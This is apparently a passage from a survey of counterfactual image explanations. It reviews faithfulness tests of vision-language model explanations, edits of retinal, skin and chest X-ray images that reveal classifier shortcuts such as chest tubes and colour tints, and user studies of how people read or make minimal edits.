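With a description in words, accuracy was not much better than guessing. The test was hard because the photographs in each pair were alike, and GPT-5.6-Terra wrote the descriptions itself, so an ornithologist might have written better ones. Still, words seem to miss much of what these features respond to. Adding the altered pictures raised accuracy by one or two percentage points, less than adding ordinary photographs that don't activate the feature. On ImageNet, with the same network, the altered pictures slightly reduced accuracy. Gu and colleagues also left out features that often activate on the background, so the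 test provides little evidence about names for shortcuts such as the water behind a bird.

Another difficulty is that a move towards a named concept may change more than that concept. *SCALE* (2026), which steers counterfactuals for images of cancer tissue, represents each concept by averaging the complete lists f of the image tiles that activate it most. The average therefore also includes whatever else those tiles have in common.

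### Changing a concept to test a stated reason

Vision-language models can generate verbal explanations without any search, and researchers can test those explanations by editing the picture. Sani and colleagues describe an informal test of this kind on Google's image labelling service. The service labelled a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand as a gun. After somebody crudely recoloured the hand to look light-skinned, it labelled the same object a monocular. Both labels were wrong, but the change suggested that skin colour affected the label.

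Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, turned their earlier automated check into a set of 300 tests. In each test, a model answers a question about a picture and explains its answer, and an image editor then changes up to two of the visual concepts cited in the explanation. The program checks that the change is mainly in the right place and asks the model the original question again. An edit scores 1 if the new answer and explanation both fit the altered picture, and 0 otherwise.

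In one example, a model's explanation for identifying a racket cited its strings. The editor replaced the strings with a solid surface, but the model gave the same answer and its explanation still mentioned strings. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average score of the six models, 0.60, and the others scored between 0.44 and 0.57. All six date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better. The scoring seems fairly reliable. Two people who judged 100 of the edits agreed on 88, and the automatic score matched their verdict on 83 of those. But replacing the model that picked the concepts and judged the answers lowered the best score from 0.60 to 0.54.

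A failure is more informative than a pass. Suppose a model identifies a stop sign and gives its octagonal shape as the reason. The editor makes the sign square, and the model still answers "stop sign" but now cites the word on it. This rightly counts as a pass, because the word is enough to identify the sign. But the model may have relied on the word all along, in which case its first explanation was false. Ding and colleagues accept that a pass means only that the test found no inconsistency.

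### When a named change is not a small one

The edits in these tests can be large. The check used by Ding and colleagues allows changes in up to 30% of the picture outside the target region. The shortest list of named changes also isn't necessarily the smallest change to the picture, or the smallest that would affect the classifier.

In *V-CECE*, Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues tried to find the smallest named changes to a street scene that would alter the output of classifiers that decide whether a car should stop or move. Their program compares the objects in the scene with those in a scene of the target class to find which objects to add, remove or replace. It measures the size of a replacement by the distance between the two objects' names in WordNet, a database of word meanings. An image editor then makes the changes one at a time until the classifier's answer changes. Replacing a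 car with a truck may count as a small change even if it repaints a quarter of the picture. The program also can't guarantee that it makes the fewest edits needed, because the number of edits depends on their order.

If the list of objects contained everything a classifier used, making all the changes should always produce the target class. With DenseNet, a standard image classifier, the answer changed in only 85% to 89% of cases, depending on the order of the edits. In one scene where a car blocked the road, removing the car changed the answer from "stop" to "move" for the human judges and for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a vision-language model from 2024. DenseNet's answer changed only after six edits, which also removed the pavement and a building.

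For the scenes in the human survey, people thought the answer should change after 2.21 edits on average, but DenseNet needed 5.22. Spanos and colleagues take this as a sign that DenseNet doesn't reason in terms of objects as people do. That is plausible, but faults introduced by the editor make it less certain. The judges found visible faults in about 40% of DenseNet's final pictures, so the classifier may have changed its answer because of the accumulated damage rather than the last object on the list.

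## Anatomy in medical images

A wrong explanation is more serious in medicine than in birdwatching because doctors may act on it. Doctors treat a pneumothorax, a lung collapsed by air that has got in around it, by putting a tube into the chest. A classifier that has learned to recognise the tube will find patients who already have treatment and may miss those who still need it. Nobody will notice this problem if the classifier's explanation mentions only the lung.

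Medicine also has a settled vocabulary, so experts can check an edit. In a diabetic patient's retina, for example, an ophthalmologist looks for microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels), haemorrhages and exudates (yellowish deposits), and a colleague can say whether an edited photograph contains them. According to *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care* (2026), medical counterfactuals should be physiologically plausible and faithful to the original model. These requirements can conflict, because a model may respond to something that isn't physiological, such as the tube.

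### Lesions in the retina

Boreiko's team tried sparse edits on retinal photographs in *Visual explanations for the detection of diabetic retinopathy from retinal fundus images* (2022). Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues reported in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* (2025) that these edits made a diseased eye look healthy by covering the lesions with artificial-looking blood vessels. Someone who took such an edit literally would conclude that healthy eyes have more vessels, but the growth of new vessels is a sign of the most advanced stage of the disease.

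Ilanchezian and colleagues used a diffusion model to edit retinal photographs. Their classifier sorts the photographs into diseased and normal, with mild disease counted as normal. Edits towards "diseased" added spots resembling microaneurysms, haemorrhages, exudates and cotton wool spots (small pale patches). Edits towards "normal" removed most lesions and left the optic disc and main vessels largely unchanged.

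Two classifiers guided these edits, a plain one that classified 92.4% of photographs correctly and a robust one that classified 90.0% correctly. The plain classifier's gradient produced lesions that were hardly noticeable, so the program starts from the robust gradient and turns it toward the plain one until the two are within a fixed angle. For example, if the limit were 30 degrees and the gradients were 70 degrees apart, the edit would follow a direction 30 degrees from the plain gradient. This produces clear lesions, but they partly reflect the less accurate robust classifier.

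Removed lesions are weaker evidence about the classifier than added ones. When only the plain classifier guided the diffusion model, it removed lesions but added hardly any, so the diffusion model probably does much of the removing by itself.

The two directions also need edits of different sizes. Ilanchezian and colleagues varied λ, here the weight on staying close to the original. The share of edits that changed the classifier's answer depended on the direction:

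| λ | Changed from normal to diseased | Changed from diseased to normal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 95.9% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 98.6% | 86% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 94% |

A few small lesions are enough to make a retina count as diseased, but making a badly diseased one count as normal can require removing many. Because "normal" includes mild disease, the smallest sufficient edit can leave some lesions behind, so it may not show a healthy eye. With a weaker penalty (λ = 0.2), the lesions usually disappeared completely, but the vessels also changed, and some became straighter. Ilanchezian and colleagues think the method may have picked up vessel changes that accompany the disease. Alternatively, the weaker penalty may simply have let the generator redraw more of the image.

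Ten people, six of them ophthalmologists, tried to pick out the edited photograph from sets of three. They found the diffusion edits 36.3% of the time, when guessing would give 33.3%. The ophthalmologists found the sparse edits 90.4% of the time.

Realistic edits could still be medically meaningless, so five ophthalmologists graded 20 real and 20 edited photographs as healthy or as diseased enough to refer. Their grades matched the intended class for 78% of the edited photographs and the true class for 81% of the real ones. If the edits had been invisible, the ophthalmologists would have graded the edited photographs by their original condition and mostly missed the intended class. This is good evidence that the edits add and remove visible signs of disease. The estimate for edited photographs is imprecise, with a confidence interval of roughly 64% to 88%. The researchers had also selected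 edits that most people in the first test took for real.

The graders gave a diagnosis but did not name any lesions. The researchers supplied the names by describing what they saw in the pictures. They didn't add one kind of lesion at a time, so the study shows that the classifier responds to the mixture but not whether it responds to, say, exudates alone. *Mediffusion* (2024) has the same limitation. Seven doctors made 280 assessments of how visible a condition was after an edit and found the changes more noticeable than those of a comparison method, but the condition had been named beforehand.

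Edits towards rare stages of retinopathy mostly failed. The two most severe stages made up only about 1% of the classifier's training photographs. Edits towards them usually added a couple of haemorrhages but left out the heavier bleeding and laser scars that real cases show. The classifier's probability for the target stage fell below 0.25.

Ilanchezian and colleagues also edited OCT scans, which show the retina in cross-section. The ophthalmologists identified edits towards "normal" 66.7% of the time. In badly diseased eyes, the edits filled in the cavities but did not restore the thickness of the retinal layers, which clinicians check before they call a scan healthy. The classifier still gave all the edited scans high scores for the target class. This suggests that it can label a retina healthy without normal layer thickness, which could be tested directly by changing only the thickness.

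### Two dermatologists and five skin classifiers

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, asked dermatologists to name the features that differed between edited images. They audited five classifiers, two of them smartphone apps, on photographs of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and harmless look-alikes such as moles. For each photograph and classifier, a GAN produced one edited version that the classifier labelled benign and one that it labelled malignant. Two dermatologists, working independently and without knowing which version was which, picked the one that looked more like melanoma and recorded every difference they noticed.

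The dermatologists typed descriptions of the first 100 pairs in their own words. The researchers grouped these into standard terms, such as "prominence of skin grooves". The dermatologists used those terms for the remaining pairs, adding new ones if necessary. Twenty pairs took about half an hour. The 192 photographs and five classifiers produced 960 pairs, so at that rate each dermatologist needed about 24 hours.

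For every classifier, the most common difference was how dark the lesion was. The darker version was usually the malignant one, which agrees with how dermatologists judge lesions. ModelDerm, an academic classifier, was an exception on images taken with a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument. It had not been trained on such images. Some classifiers also responded to irregular pigment networks or a blue-white veil over the lesion, both recognised signs of melanoma. But the dermatologists also recorded differences outside the lesion, including hair, skin texture, brown spots and a pink tint over the whole picture.

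How often a difference appears is only a rough guide to how much it affects the classifier. Hair, for instance, can change only in photographs where it is plausible, and the dermatologists may have missed subtle changes that have a large effect.

The tint was easy to test because a program can change an image's colour without redrawing anything. DeGrave and colleagues shifted the colour of 20,260 images and recorded the classifiers' outputs. One classifier, DeepDerm, rated pinker versions as more benign, and another, Scanoma, rated them as more malignant, as the edited pairs had suggested. The largest effect was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output. The edits changed the classifiers' outputs and showed where the images differed, dermatologists supplied the word "pinker", and this separate experiment confirmed that the classifiers respond to the tint. The other names have less support because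 the researchers had no reliable way to add a pigment network, for example, without changing other things.

A pink tint is not an anatomical feature, and DeGrave and colleagues found no dermatological literature that treats it as a sign of melanoma. A counterfactual explanation that reveals the tint is still faithful, because the classifiers do respond to it. The fault is in the classifiers, and a clinic that knows about it can take care with lighting and camera settings.

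Sometimes, though, the generator itself introduces the odd feature. To show this, DeGrave and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs without dots, then trained generators on a version of the collection with a red dot in the corner of every melanoma photograph. In the older generator design, a second network checks whether each edited picture resembles real pictures that receive the target answer. This generator altered the dot, although the classifier had no reason to use it. In the newer design, which the main audit used, the second network checks only whether the edited picture resembles any real photograph. This generator did not alter the dot.

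The newer design can still mix properties that occur together. In clinical photographs, the malignant version often had darker skin around the lesion. DeGrave and colleagues couldn't tell whether this represented a darker skin tone or poorer lighting, because the generator may combine the two. A developer would need to know which, since better lighting won't fix a classifier that responds to skin tone.

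### Heart size, fluid and the chest tube

Heart size is easier to check because doctors measure it. The cardiothoracic ratio is the heart's width divided by the chest's width, and a ratio above about 0.5 usually indicates an enlarged heart. A heart 15 cm wide in a chest 28 cm wide gives 0.54, and an edit that narrows the heart to 13 cm lowers the ratio to 0.46.

In *Explaining the black-box smoothly*, Singla, Eslami and colleagues (2023) used this ratio to assess edits for enlarged hearts. For pleural effusion, or fluid around the lung, they scored how healthy the costophrenic recess looked. Fluid fills in this normally sharp corner between the ribs and the diaphragm. In one example, an edit away from "effusion" removes the fluid's curved upper edge. They took the names of these features from the clinical definitions of the two conditions. Of the explanation types tested with 12 radiology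 residents, only these edits significantly improved understanding of the classifier's decisions compared with no explanation.

Singla and colleagues conclude that the classifier relied on clinically relevant features. Their evidence does not establish this, because their generator has the older design that altered the red dot, so it could enlarge the heart even if the classifier mostly used something else. Sani and colleagues propose adding a realistic effusion and seeing whether the classifier's answer changes, which would be a better test if nothing but the fluid changed.

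Their method also uses an object detector to preserve pacemakers and other devices. This keeps the edited X-ray recognisable as the same patient's, but makes it harder to discover that a classifier relies on a device.

Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, didn't protect devices in this way. They used an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an X-ray into a shorter list of numbers z and rebuild it. If D is the rebuilding network and f is the classifier's score for a condition, an edit moves z along the gradient of the score:

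z′ = z + λ · ∂f(D(z))/∂z

Rebuilding the X-ray for a series of values of λ produces a short animation in which the condition appears or fades.

The animation changes with the length of the list z. With a long list, edits for an enlarged heart made spotty changes around the heart. With a shorter list, the heart's size seemed to change, and with one that was too short, the ribs disappeared. Yet the edits from long lists overlapped better with the boxes that experts had drawn around the heart. An edit can therefore be better at locating the right organ but worse at showing which property of that organ matters.

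Two radiologists examined 240 predictions, half of them wrong, covering six conditions, once with the animations and once with ordinary heat maps. On a five-point scale, the animations raised their confidence in correct predictions by an average of 0.15 and had no significant effect on their confidence in wrong ones, which the researchers had expected to fall. The animations seem to have been better at showing what the classifier used than at showing when it was mistaken.

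The radiologists' view was generally favourable, except for pneumothorax. One was sure that the classifier sometimes predicted pneumothorax just because there was a chest tube. The classifier ranked a random X-ray with pneumothorax above one without it 78% of the time, but the regions changed by the edits barely overlapped with the areas experts had marked. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the 224-by-224-pixel input was too coarse to show the fine detail at the lung's edge, which would explain why the classifier relied on another cue. The radiologist's name for that cue, "chest tube", is very plausible, but nobody erased the tube from an X-ray to confirm it.

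Compressing and rebuilding X-rays with the autoencoder, without any edit, lowered the classifier's average score by 0.12 when the condition was present. The classifier was apparently using details that the autoencoder had discarded, so an animation made with that autoencoder can't show them.

Another approach takes the names from radiology reports. Sadashivaiah and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Chest X-ray Pathology Models using Textual Concepts*, use a vision-language model to find phrases whose addition changes a classifier's answer from "no finding" to a disease. (Their method, CoCoX, is unrelated to Akula and colleagues' method of the same name.) For an enlarged heart, the top phrases included increased cardiac diameter and increased cardiothoracic ratio. These are sensible but close to the definition of the disease, and a vision-language model trained on X-rays and their reports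 might associate them with the disease regardless of which features the classifier uses.

### Attributes that experts could see but not explain

Some medical classifiers predict things that doctors don't normally read from an image, so there is no list of recognised signs. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) applied StylEx to eight predictions made from retinal photographs, photographs of the front of the eye, and chest X-rays. Some of these predictions were of this kind, and others were ones that doctors make routinely. For each attribute that StylEx found, a clinical specialist described what changed in the pictures. A panel that also included social scientists and engineers then discussed why this might affect the prediction.

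| Prediction | What changed as the score rose | Panel's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Cataract | Spokes in the lens | Known sign |
| Abnormal chest X-ray | Larger left side of the heart | Known sign |
| Smoker | Wider retinal veins | Known association |
| Low haemoglobin | Thicker eyeliner | Probably reflects sex and age |
| Poorly controlled blood sugar | Paler eyelid margins | Possibly gland disease linked to diabetes |
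| Male sex, from the retina | More visible vessels beneath the retina | Opposite of earlier findings, perhaps due to the dataset |

The cataract and heart results show that the procedure can recover signs that doctors already know. The eyeliner result shows why the specialist's description and the panel's explanation need to be separate. "Thicker eyeliner" is an accurate name for what changed, and adding eyeliner raised the classifier's score. Low haemoglobin is common among women of reproductive age, who are also more likely to wear eyeliner. As with the Capricorn in Wachter and colleagues' example, the explanation can be right about the classifier even though eyeliner has no effect on haemoglobin.

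Lang and colleagues found that exposure, another feature that isn't anatomy, affected whether the classifier labelled a chest X-ray abnormal. The panel suggested that hospitals often use portable machines for sicker patients, and that these machines produce images of more variable quality. The paper is inconsistent about the direction of this effect. Its results section describes darker, over-exposed images, while its abstract refers to underexposure, so a developer would have to check the images before trying to correct the fault.

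The panel's reasoning can be ingenious but inconclusive. A pale ring around the cornea and high blood sugar both become more common with age, yet a thicker ring lowered the predicted chance of high blood sugar. The panel pointed out that the photographs came from a screening programme that refers its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older patients who remain may be unusually healthy. This would explain the result, but it is a hypothesis about who was in the dataset, so looking at more edited photographs can't test it.

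The paler eyelid margins are more interesting medically, since they could be a sign of diabetes that doctors have overlooked. Lang and colleagues present this as a subject for research and warn against using it for screening. They also admit that experts could see some attributes change in the animation but could not clearly describe or explain them, even though each change was isolated and anatomy has a settled vocabulary.

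### Edits that begin with a measurement

Some recent studies avoid the problem by defining the change before making the edit. Havaei describes *PRISM* (2025), in which language guides a diffusion model to show, for example, how a patient's X-ray would look without a particular disease. *Neuro-Geometric Graph Transformers with Differentiable Radiographic Geometry for Spinal X-Ray Image Analysis* (2026) makes more precise edits, changing the geometry of the vertebrae and discs by specified amounts. The classifier's disease scores rose steadily as the abnormality grew. A steady rise is better evidence than a single changed answer, because an accidental flaw in the image would be unlikely to raise the score at every step. However, these methods can test only features that somebody has specified, so they would be unlikely to reveal the eyeliner or the chest tube.

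A lung study gives figures for individual properties. *CT-integrated pathophysiology-guided, clinically causal cognition-led interpretable lesion context characterization and risk reasoning* (2025) concerns a system that predicts complications of microwave ablation, in which doctors destroy a tumour with a heated needle. The researchers altered one property at a time and recorded how the predicted risk changed:

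| Change | Predicted complication | Average change in probability | Cases in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour 5 mm further from the lung's lining | Pneumothorax | −0.11 | 84% |
| Tumour 3 mm closer to a blood vessel | Bleeding | +0.08 | 82% |
| Adhesions (tissue stuck together) switched on or off | Reaction of the lining | +0.06 | 77% |

The risk moved in the expected direction in 77% to 84% of cases. About half would have done so if the properties had no consistent effect, so the system does seem to respond to all three. The size of the effect varied a great deal between patients, with a standard deviation of 0.06 to 0.09, nearly as large as the averages. Because the risk did not move as expected in the remaining cases, a name that holds for the system in general may still be wrong for a particular patient.

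## What people make of minimal edits

A dermatologist looking at an edited photograph already knows what a pigment network is, but most people who might use an explanation have no such training, and researchers rarely test their methods on these people. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of 127 papers on counterfactual explanations. Only 36 of those papers included any test with users, and about 7% compared rival algorithms.

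The few studies that use images measure different outcomes:

- Learning the species means that people can classify new photographs correctly without help.
- Predicting the classifier means that they can anticipate its answers, including its mistakes.
- Naming the feature means that they can identify the property the classifier responds to.

An edit that helps people understand a classifier may not help them recognise what the image shows. If a classifier relies on the water behind a bird, an edit that adds water would help people predict its outputs and name the feature it uses, but they would learn nothing about the bird. An edit that changes the beak might help them learn to recognise the bird but mislead them about the classifier.

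### How people edit images themselves

Delaney and colleagues asked people to edit images themselves, without showing them a program's edits, and then compared the results with four algorithms' edits of the same images.

The researchers used two networks. One read handwritten digits with 98.9% accuracy, and the other sorted doodles of bicycles, giraffes, helicopters, mushrooms and pizzas with 97.0% accuracy. The researchers randomly chose 50 digits and 30 doodles that the networks had misclassified. Forty-two computer science students each edited all the digits, and five other people each edited all the doodles in a pilot study, for a total of 2,250 edits.

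Participants edited images with an on-screen pen and eraser. For each image, they saw the program's label and the correct one, for example a 5 that the program had labelled as a 3. Their instructions were to make changes "to help the program correctly label the image". Half of the 42 students were told to make the smallest possible changes.

Min-Edit, the simplest of the four algorithms, is Wachter and colleagues' original search. CEM-PN and VLK add a network that keeps the edits realistic, and VLK also pulls each edit towards typical members of the target class. The fourth, Revise, searches inside a generative model.

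On the digits, people made significantly larger edits than Min-Edit, CEM-PN and VLK did, by both L1 and L2 distance. The students who had to keep their changes small made smaller edits than the other students, but their edits were still larger than those of these three algorithms. Revise, by contrast, made larger edits than people did by L1 distance and edits of about the same size by L2.

The contrast between people's edits and the algorithms' edits is clearest in the doodles. The network mistook one helicopter for a mushroom. People added rotor blades, while Min-Edit, CEM-PN and VLK altered a few pixels that a viewer would hardly notice, and Revise found no edit. The network also mistook a pizza for a mushroom. The pizza was unfinished because the original artists had only 20 seconds for each doodle, and people filled in what was missing.

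Delaney and colleagues also measured how typical the edited images were of the target class. One measure was the network's average confidence in that class when random parts of the network were switched off. For another, they trained a simple classifier on only the edited images and compared its accuracy with that of one trained on well-chosen real examples. A score of 50 means the classifier trained on edited images was half as accurate.

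| Editor | Confidence, digits | Confidence, doodles | Training score, digits | Training score, doodles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-Edit | 0.62 | 0.34 | 42.7 | 41.3 |
| CEM-PN | 0.59 | 0.19 | 43.2 | 41.5 |
| VLK | 0.66 | 0.31 | 49.3 | 45.9 |
| Revise | 0.33 | 0.16 | 45.8 | 49.4 |
| People | 0.94 | 0.71 | 50.1 | 56.0 |

People did best on all four, although VLK almost matched them on the training score for digits. The confidence figures are partly expected, since an algorithm that stops just past the decision boundary produces images that the network classifies with low confidence. Revise's low scores are more informative because its edits were as large as people's, which means size alone doesn't explain why the network was more confident about people's edits.

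Before making these comparisons, the researchers averaged everyone's edits of an image into a single picture. Averaging can't have exaggerated the size of people's edits. If two people each turn 10 white pixels black, in different places, each edit has an L1 length of 10 and an L2 length of about 3.2. Their average turns 20 pixels grey, with the same L1 length but an L2 length of about 2.2. But averaging smooths out individual quirks, so it may have made people's edits look more typical of the class than they were.

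### What the rotor blades show

Delaney and colleagues treat people's edits as the ground truth for what a counterfactual explanation should look like. They conclude that people look for minimal differences in meaningful features, not in pixels. The helicopter example fits this well, since anyone who knows what a helicopter is sees a rotor as a single change.

The conclusion about explanations doesn't follow, because the participants were asked to help the program label the image correctly. They weren't asked what the program had relied on, and they had little means of finding out, so they could reasonably respond by drawing a better helicopter. The study therefore shows what people count as a meaningful difference between a helicopter and a mushroom, but not what a faithful explanation has to look like. If changing a few pixels is enough to make the network label an image "helicopter", then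 rotor blades aren't necessary for that label, and an explanation that showed only the blades would hide this.

The instructions to make small changes were also hard to follow. As Delaney and colleagues describe it, the editing tool had buttons to draw, erase and reset, but didn't show how the network would label the new picture. Students couldn't stop as soon as the label changed, as an algorithm can, so they had good reason to add a bit more to be safe.

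Finally, the target class was always the correct one, so the students were turning a poor 5 into a better 5. Someone turning a clear 3 into an 8 might make a much smaller edit, such as closing the two gaps on the left.

### Learning to tell birds apart

Goyal and colleagues tested whether their method of exchanging regions between two photographs could help teach people to recognise birds. In each session, participants learned two species, called Alpha and Bravo, from nine training photographs and then classified five new ones from memory. During training, they received feedback only after a wrong answer. The feedback was either a pair of photographs with the regions to exchange marked, a heat map of the region that mattered most to the classifier, or only a statement that the answer was wrong.

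Twenty-six graduate students in machine learning each completed about six sessions. They classified 78.8% of the test photographs correctly with counterfactuals, 74.3% with heat maps and 71.1% with neither, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

These differences fall short of the 95% confidence that researchers normally require. The advantage over no explanation reached 87%. The advantage over heat maps reached only 51%, which is no evidence that counterfactuals are better for teaching. A very small group of nine people with no knowledge of machine learning showed a larger gain, from 61.7% to 72.4%.

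Minimal edits may have an advantage over heat maps. In an example from *Explaining in Diffusion* (2025), an edit changes only the shape of a bird's beak, while a heat map marks both the beak and the wing, so a viewer can't tell from the heat map which matters. However, Goyal and colleagues' counterfactual feedback included a photograph of the other species in a similar pose, and seeing the two birds side by side might have helped even without the marked regions.

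Vandenhende and colleagues ran a larger study to test whether their matching of body parts helps people learn. They hired 25 people online and used 155 pairs of species. Participants first saw ten test photographs, and all of them chose the option "don't know". They then studied ten pairs of training photographs in which everything outside the marked regions was blurred. Finally, they classified the test photographs again, without that option. The researchers hid the species' names, because a name like "Red Headed Woodpecker" gives the answer away.

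| Source of the marked regions | Random photographs | Photographs chosen for a difference in part matching |
|---|---|---|
| SCOUT | 77.4% | 62.8% |
| Goyal and colleagues | 76.7% | 64.3% |
| Vandenhende and colleagues | 80.5% | 82.1% |

The fair comparison is on random photographs, where the new method leads Goyal and colleagues' by 3.8 percentage points. For the other column, Vandenhende and colleagues deliberately selected photographs on which their own method matched body parts better than the other methods did. Selecting photographs this way makes one method look better even when the methods are equally good. Suppose two methods each match the parts in half of all cases, independently of each other. Only method A will succeed in a quarter of the cases, and a test restricted to those cases will make A look far better than B.

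The results on the selected photographs do clearly establish a narrower point, that mismatched parts make an explanation worse for teaching. The new method's score hardly changed between the two columns, while Goyal and colleagues' method fell by more than 12 points. The blurring probably contributed, because a learner who sees only the wing of one species and only the head of the other can't compare the same part in both.

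### Teaching without an explanation

Later studies obtained stronger teaching effects with edits that don't explain a classifier's decision. For example, in *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) taught people to distinguish four similar species of moth or four kinds of skin lesion. They used a robust classifier to edit the training photographs, with a search much like Boreiko and colleagues', but targeted the class each picture already belonged to. The edits made a moth look more like its own species, for instance by enlarging the spots on its wings. The researchers started with edits of L2 length 8 and halved the length after each block of 16 photographs. The last two of the eight blocks contained no edits.

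All the test photographs were unedited. With edits in training, average accuracy rose from 47% to 58% on moths and from 38% to 45% on skin lesions, where guessing would give 25%. Both gains were statistically significant. Accuracy was lower, at 53% on moths and 39% on lesions, when the researchers mixed strong and weak edits at random instead of fading them out.

Participants learned all this without any words for the features, and even the classes had random Greek names. But Talbot and colleagues obtained the same 58% and 45% with unedited photographs, shown in random order, when they used the classifier's score to pick ones that people would find easy. Combining edits with easy photographs gave 60% and 47%, not significantly better than either alone, although people got through the training faster.

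Strong edits can also mislead people. Talbot and colleagues found that heavily edited moles all tended to become smooth, uniform blobs. These blobs are easy to tell apart from melanoma, but real harmless moles are much more varied.

Chiquier, Avrech and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Humans Subtle Differences with DIFFusion*, produce edits without following any classifier's gradient. They average CLIP's lists of numbers for the photographs in each class, and move the query image's list c along the difference:

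c′ = c + ω · (average of the target class − average of the original class)

A diffusion model then generates the image for c′, and the number ω sets the strength of the edit. Turning a Monarch butterfly into a Viceroy adds the dark line across the wing that entomologists already use to tell the two species apart. The researchers also edited simulated images of two types of black holes, MAD and SANE, for which astronomers had no established list of visible differences. Edits towards SANE made the wisps of light more even and the bright ring less prominent.

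People who trained with these edits learned to distinguish the classes significantly better than people who trained with unpaired images. This supports using the edits for teaching, and the black hole example suggests that an edit can even help experts find new words. But success in teaching is little evidence of faithfulness, because these edits reflect how two sets of images differ and would look the same whatever a particular classifier had learned to rely on.

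### Predicting the classifier

Studies of whether people can predict an image classifier's answers are scarcer and weaker. Akula and colleagues compared their fault-lines with nine other kinds of explanation by measuring how far people agreed with the classifier's answers on new pictures. Fault-lines scored highest. But as Delaney and colleagues point out, the 20 experts were divided among ten groups, so the expert result for fault-lines rests on two people who each saw five test pictures.

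Studies with tables of data have produced mixed results. Delaney and colleagues describe a simulated app that advised people with diabetes on insulin. Counterfactual explanations didn't make users better at predicting the right answer in new cases, and users followed the app's advice even when it was wrong. They also describe a simulated drink-driving app in which counterfactuals improved people's understanding of its predictions.

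*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) suggests one reason for the disappointing results. In its experiment, which also used tables, counterfactuals that gave a range of values significantly improved people's understanding of the model compared with no explanation, but those that gave a single alternative did not. A single alternative would tell the loan applicant that £45,000 would have been enough, while a range would tell them that anything from £45,000 to £60,000 would have been. An edited photograph is a single alternative. An animation in which a feature gradually grows is closer to a range, so it may be the better format, but the experiment did not test images.

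People can also feel that they understand a classifier without being able to predict it. In *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019) measured whether 1,150 users of QuickDraw felt they understood its classifier, but not whether they could predict its guesses. QuickDraw is a website where people draw an object and a program tries to guess what it is. For example, when the program failed to recognise an avocado, it showed some users other people's drawings of avocados and others similar drawings from different classes, such as pears.

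Users who saw more avocados felt they understood the program better and thought it more capable. The contrasting examples didn't reliably have either effect. The researchers suspect that these examples sometimes surprised people by exposing the program's limitations. If so, the lower ratings could mean that the examples were informative, which is a good reason not to judge explanations by ratings alone.

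### Naming the feature that the classifier uses

*Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to testing whether people can name what a classifier responds to. The researchers generated pictures of two imaginary animals, Peeky and Stretchy, each built from eight blocks. The animals differ in whether one pair of legs sits further in or further out. Where leg position was ambiguous, the researchers made Stretchies more often red and Peekies more often blue, so a network could improve its accuracy by using colour. They also made the shape of the blocks correlate with leg position.

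Because a program generated the images, the researchers could change one attribute at a time and record how often the network's output changed. This gave them an independent check on what the participants said.

The network was unusual in that it could also run backwards, so each list of features z corresponded to exactly one picture. Its last stage scored z with a list of weights w. To make a counterfactual, the program changed z to z + αw, where α sets the size of the step, and ran the network backwards to get the picture. This step is the shortest in feature space, by L2 distance, for a given change in score. Using the same network to produce the picture also avoids the biases of a separate generator.

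The researchers analysed responses from 192 of the 240 participants, excluding those who had misunderstood the task. One group saw rows of counterfactuals. Another saw a plain grid of 50 pictures, sorted by the network's confidence in each answer. A third saw highlighted regions showing concepts that a program had discovered in the network. Everyone then judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the network.

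| Attribute | How often changing it changed the answer | Correct with counterfactuals | Correct with plain grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of legs | 41.7% | 100.0% | 85.9% |
| Colour of animal | 7.1% | 82.3% | 59.2% |
| Shape of blocks | 3.9% | 90.3% | 93.0% |
| Posture (turning or bending) | 3.5% or 3.6% | 71.0% | 70.4% |
| Colour of background | 2.6% | 79.0% | 95.8% |

Overall, participants were right 84.5% of the time with counterfactuals and 80.8% with the plain grid, but the difference was not significant. With concepts they were right only 32% of the time, which is worse than guessing. So a developer who sorts pictures by the network's score may learn nearly as much as one who builds a system for producing counterfactuals. Counterfactuals clearly helped more with the animal's colour, which was the hidden bias and the hardest attribute to detect from the grid.

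Participants did worse on the background. Its colour shifted slightly in the edited pictures, by 0.045, compared with 0.662 for the legs on the same scale. Twenty-one participants noticed the shift, and 12 of them concluded that the background was relevant. Sixt and colleagues count this as a mistake because changing the background didn't consistently raise or lower the network's score. But these participants were not entirely wrong, because changing the background did sometimes change the network's answer, almost as often as changing the shape of the blocks did.

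Some participants ruled out colour because they had seen both red and blue animals of each kind. They expected a relevant feature to distinguish the kinds in every picture, but a network can use colour as one piece of evidence among several. The study also made naming easier than it would be in practice, because participants chose from five attributes that the researchers had already named and didn't have to work out what to call an unfamiliar edit.

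In *Interactivity x Explainability* (Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues, 2025), 24 participants made the edits themselves. They could use menus to change six parts of a bird, for example switching the wing from red to blue, and see the effect on the prediction and its explanation. In 61 of 72 trials, participants tried one change at a time and restored the original before trying another, without being told to. Naming a feature requires controlled tests of this kind. Six participants used these tests to correct their misreading of another explanation.

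Half of the participants nevertheless found these edits overwhelming. Six menus with two options each allow 64 different birds, and the explanation could change along with the picture. Participants generally preferred a much simpler aid over the editable birds, one that linked regions of the picture to the names of the bird's parts when they pointed at them. Their ratings of how well they understood the model didn't differ significantly between formats. Because the explanations were mock-ups, the study couldn't test whether anyone had identified a feature that a real classifier used.
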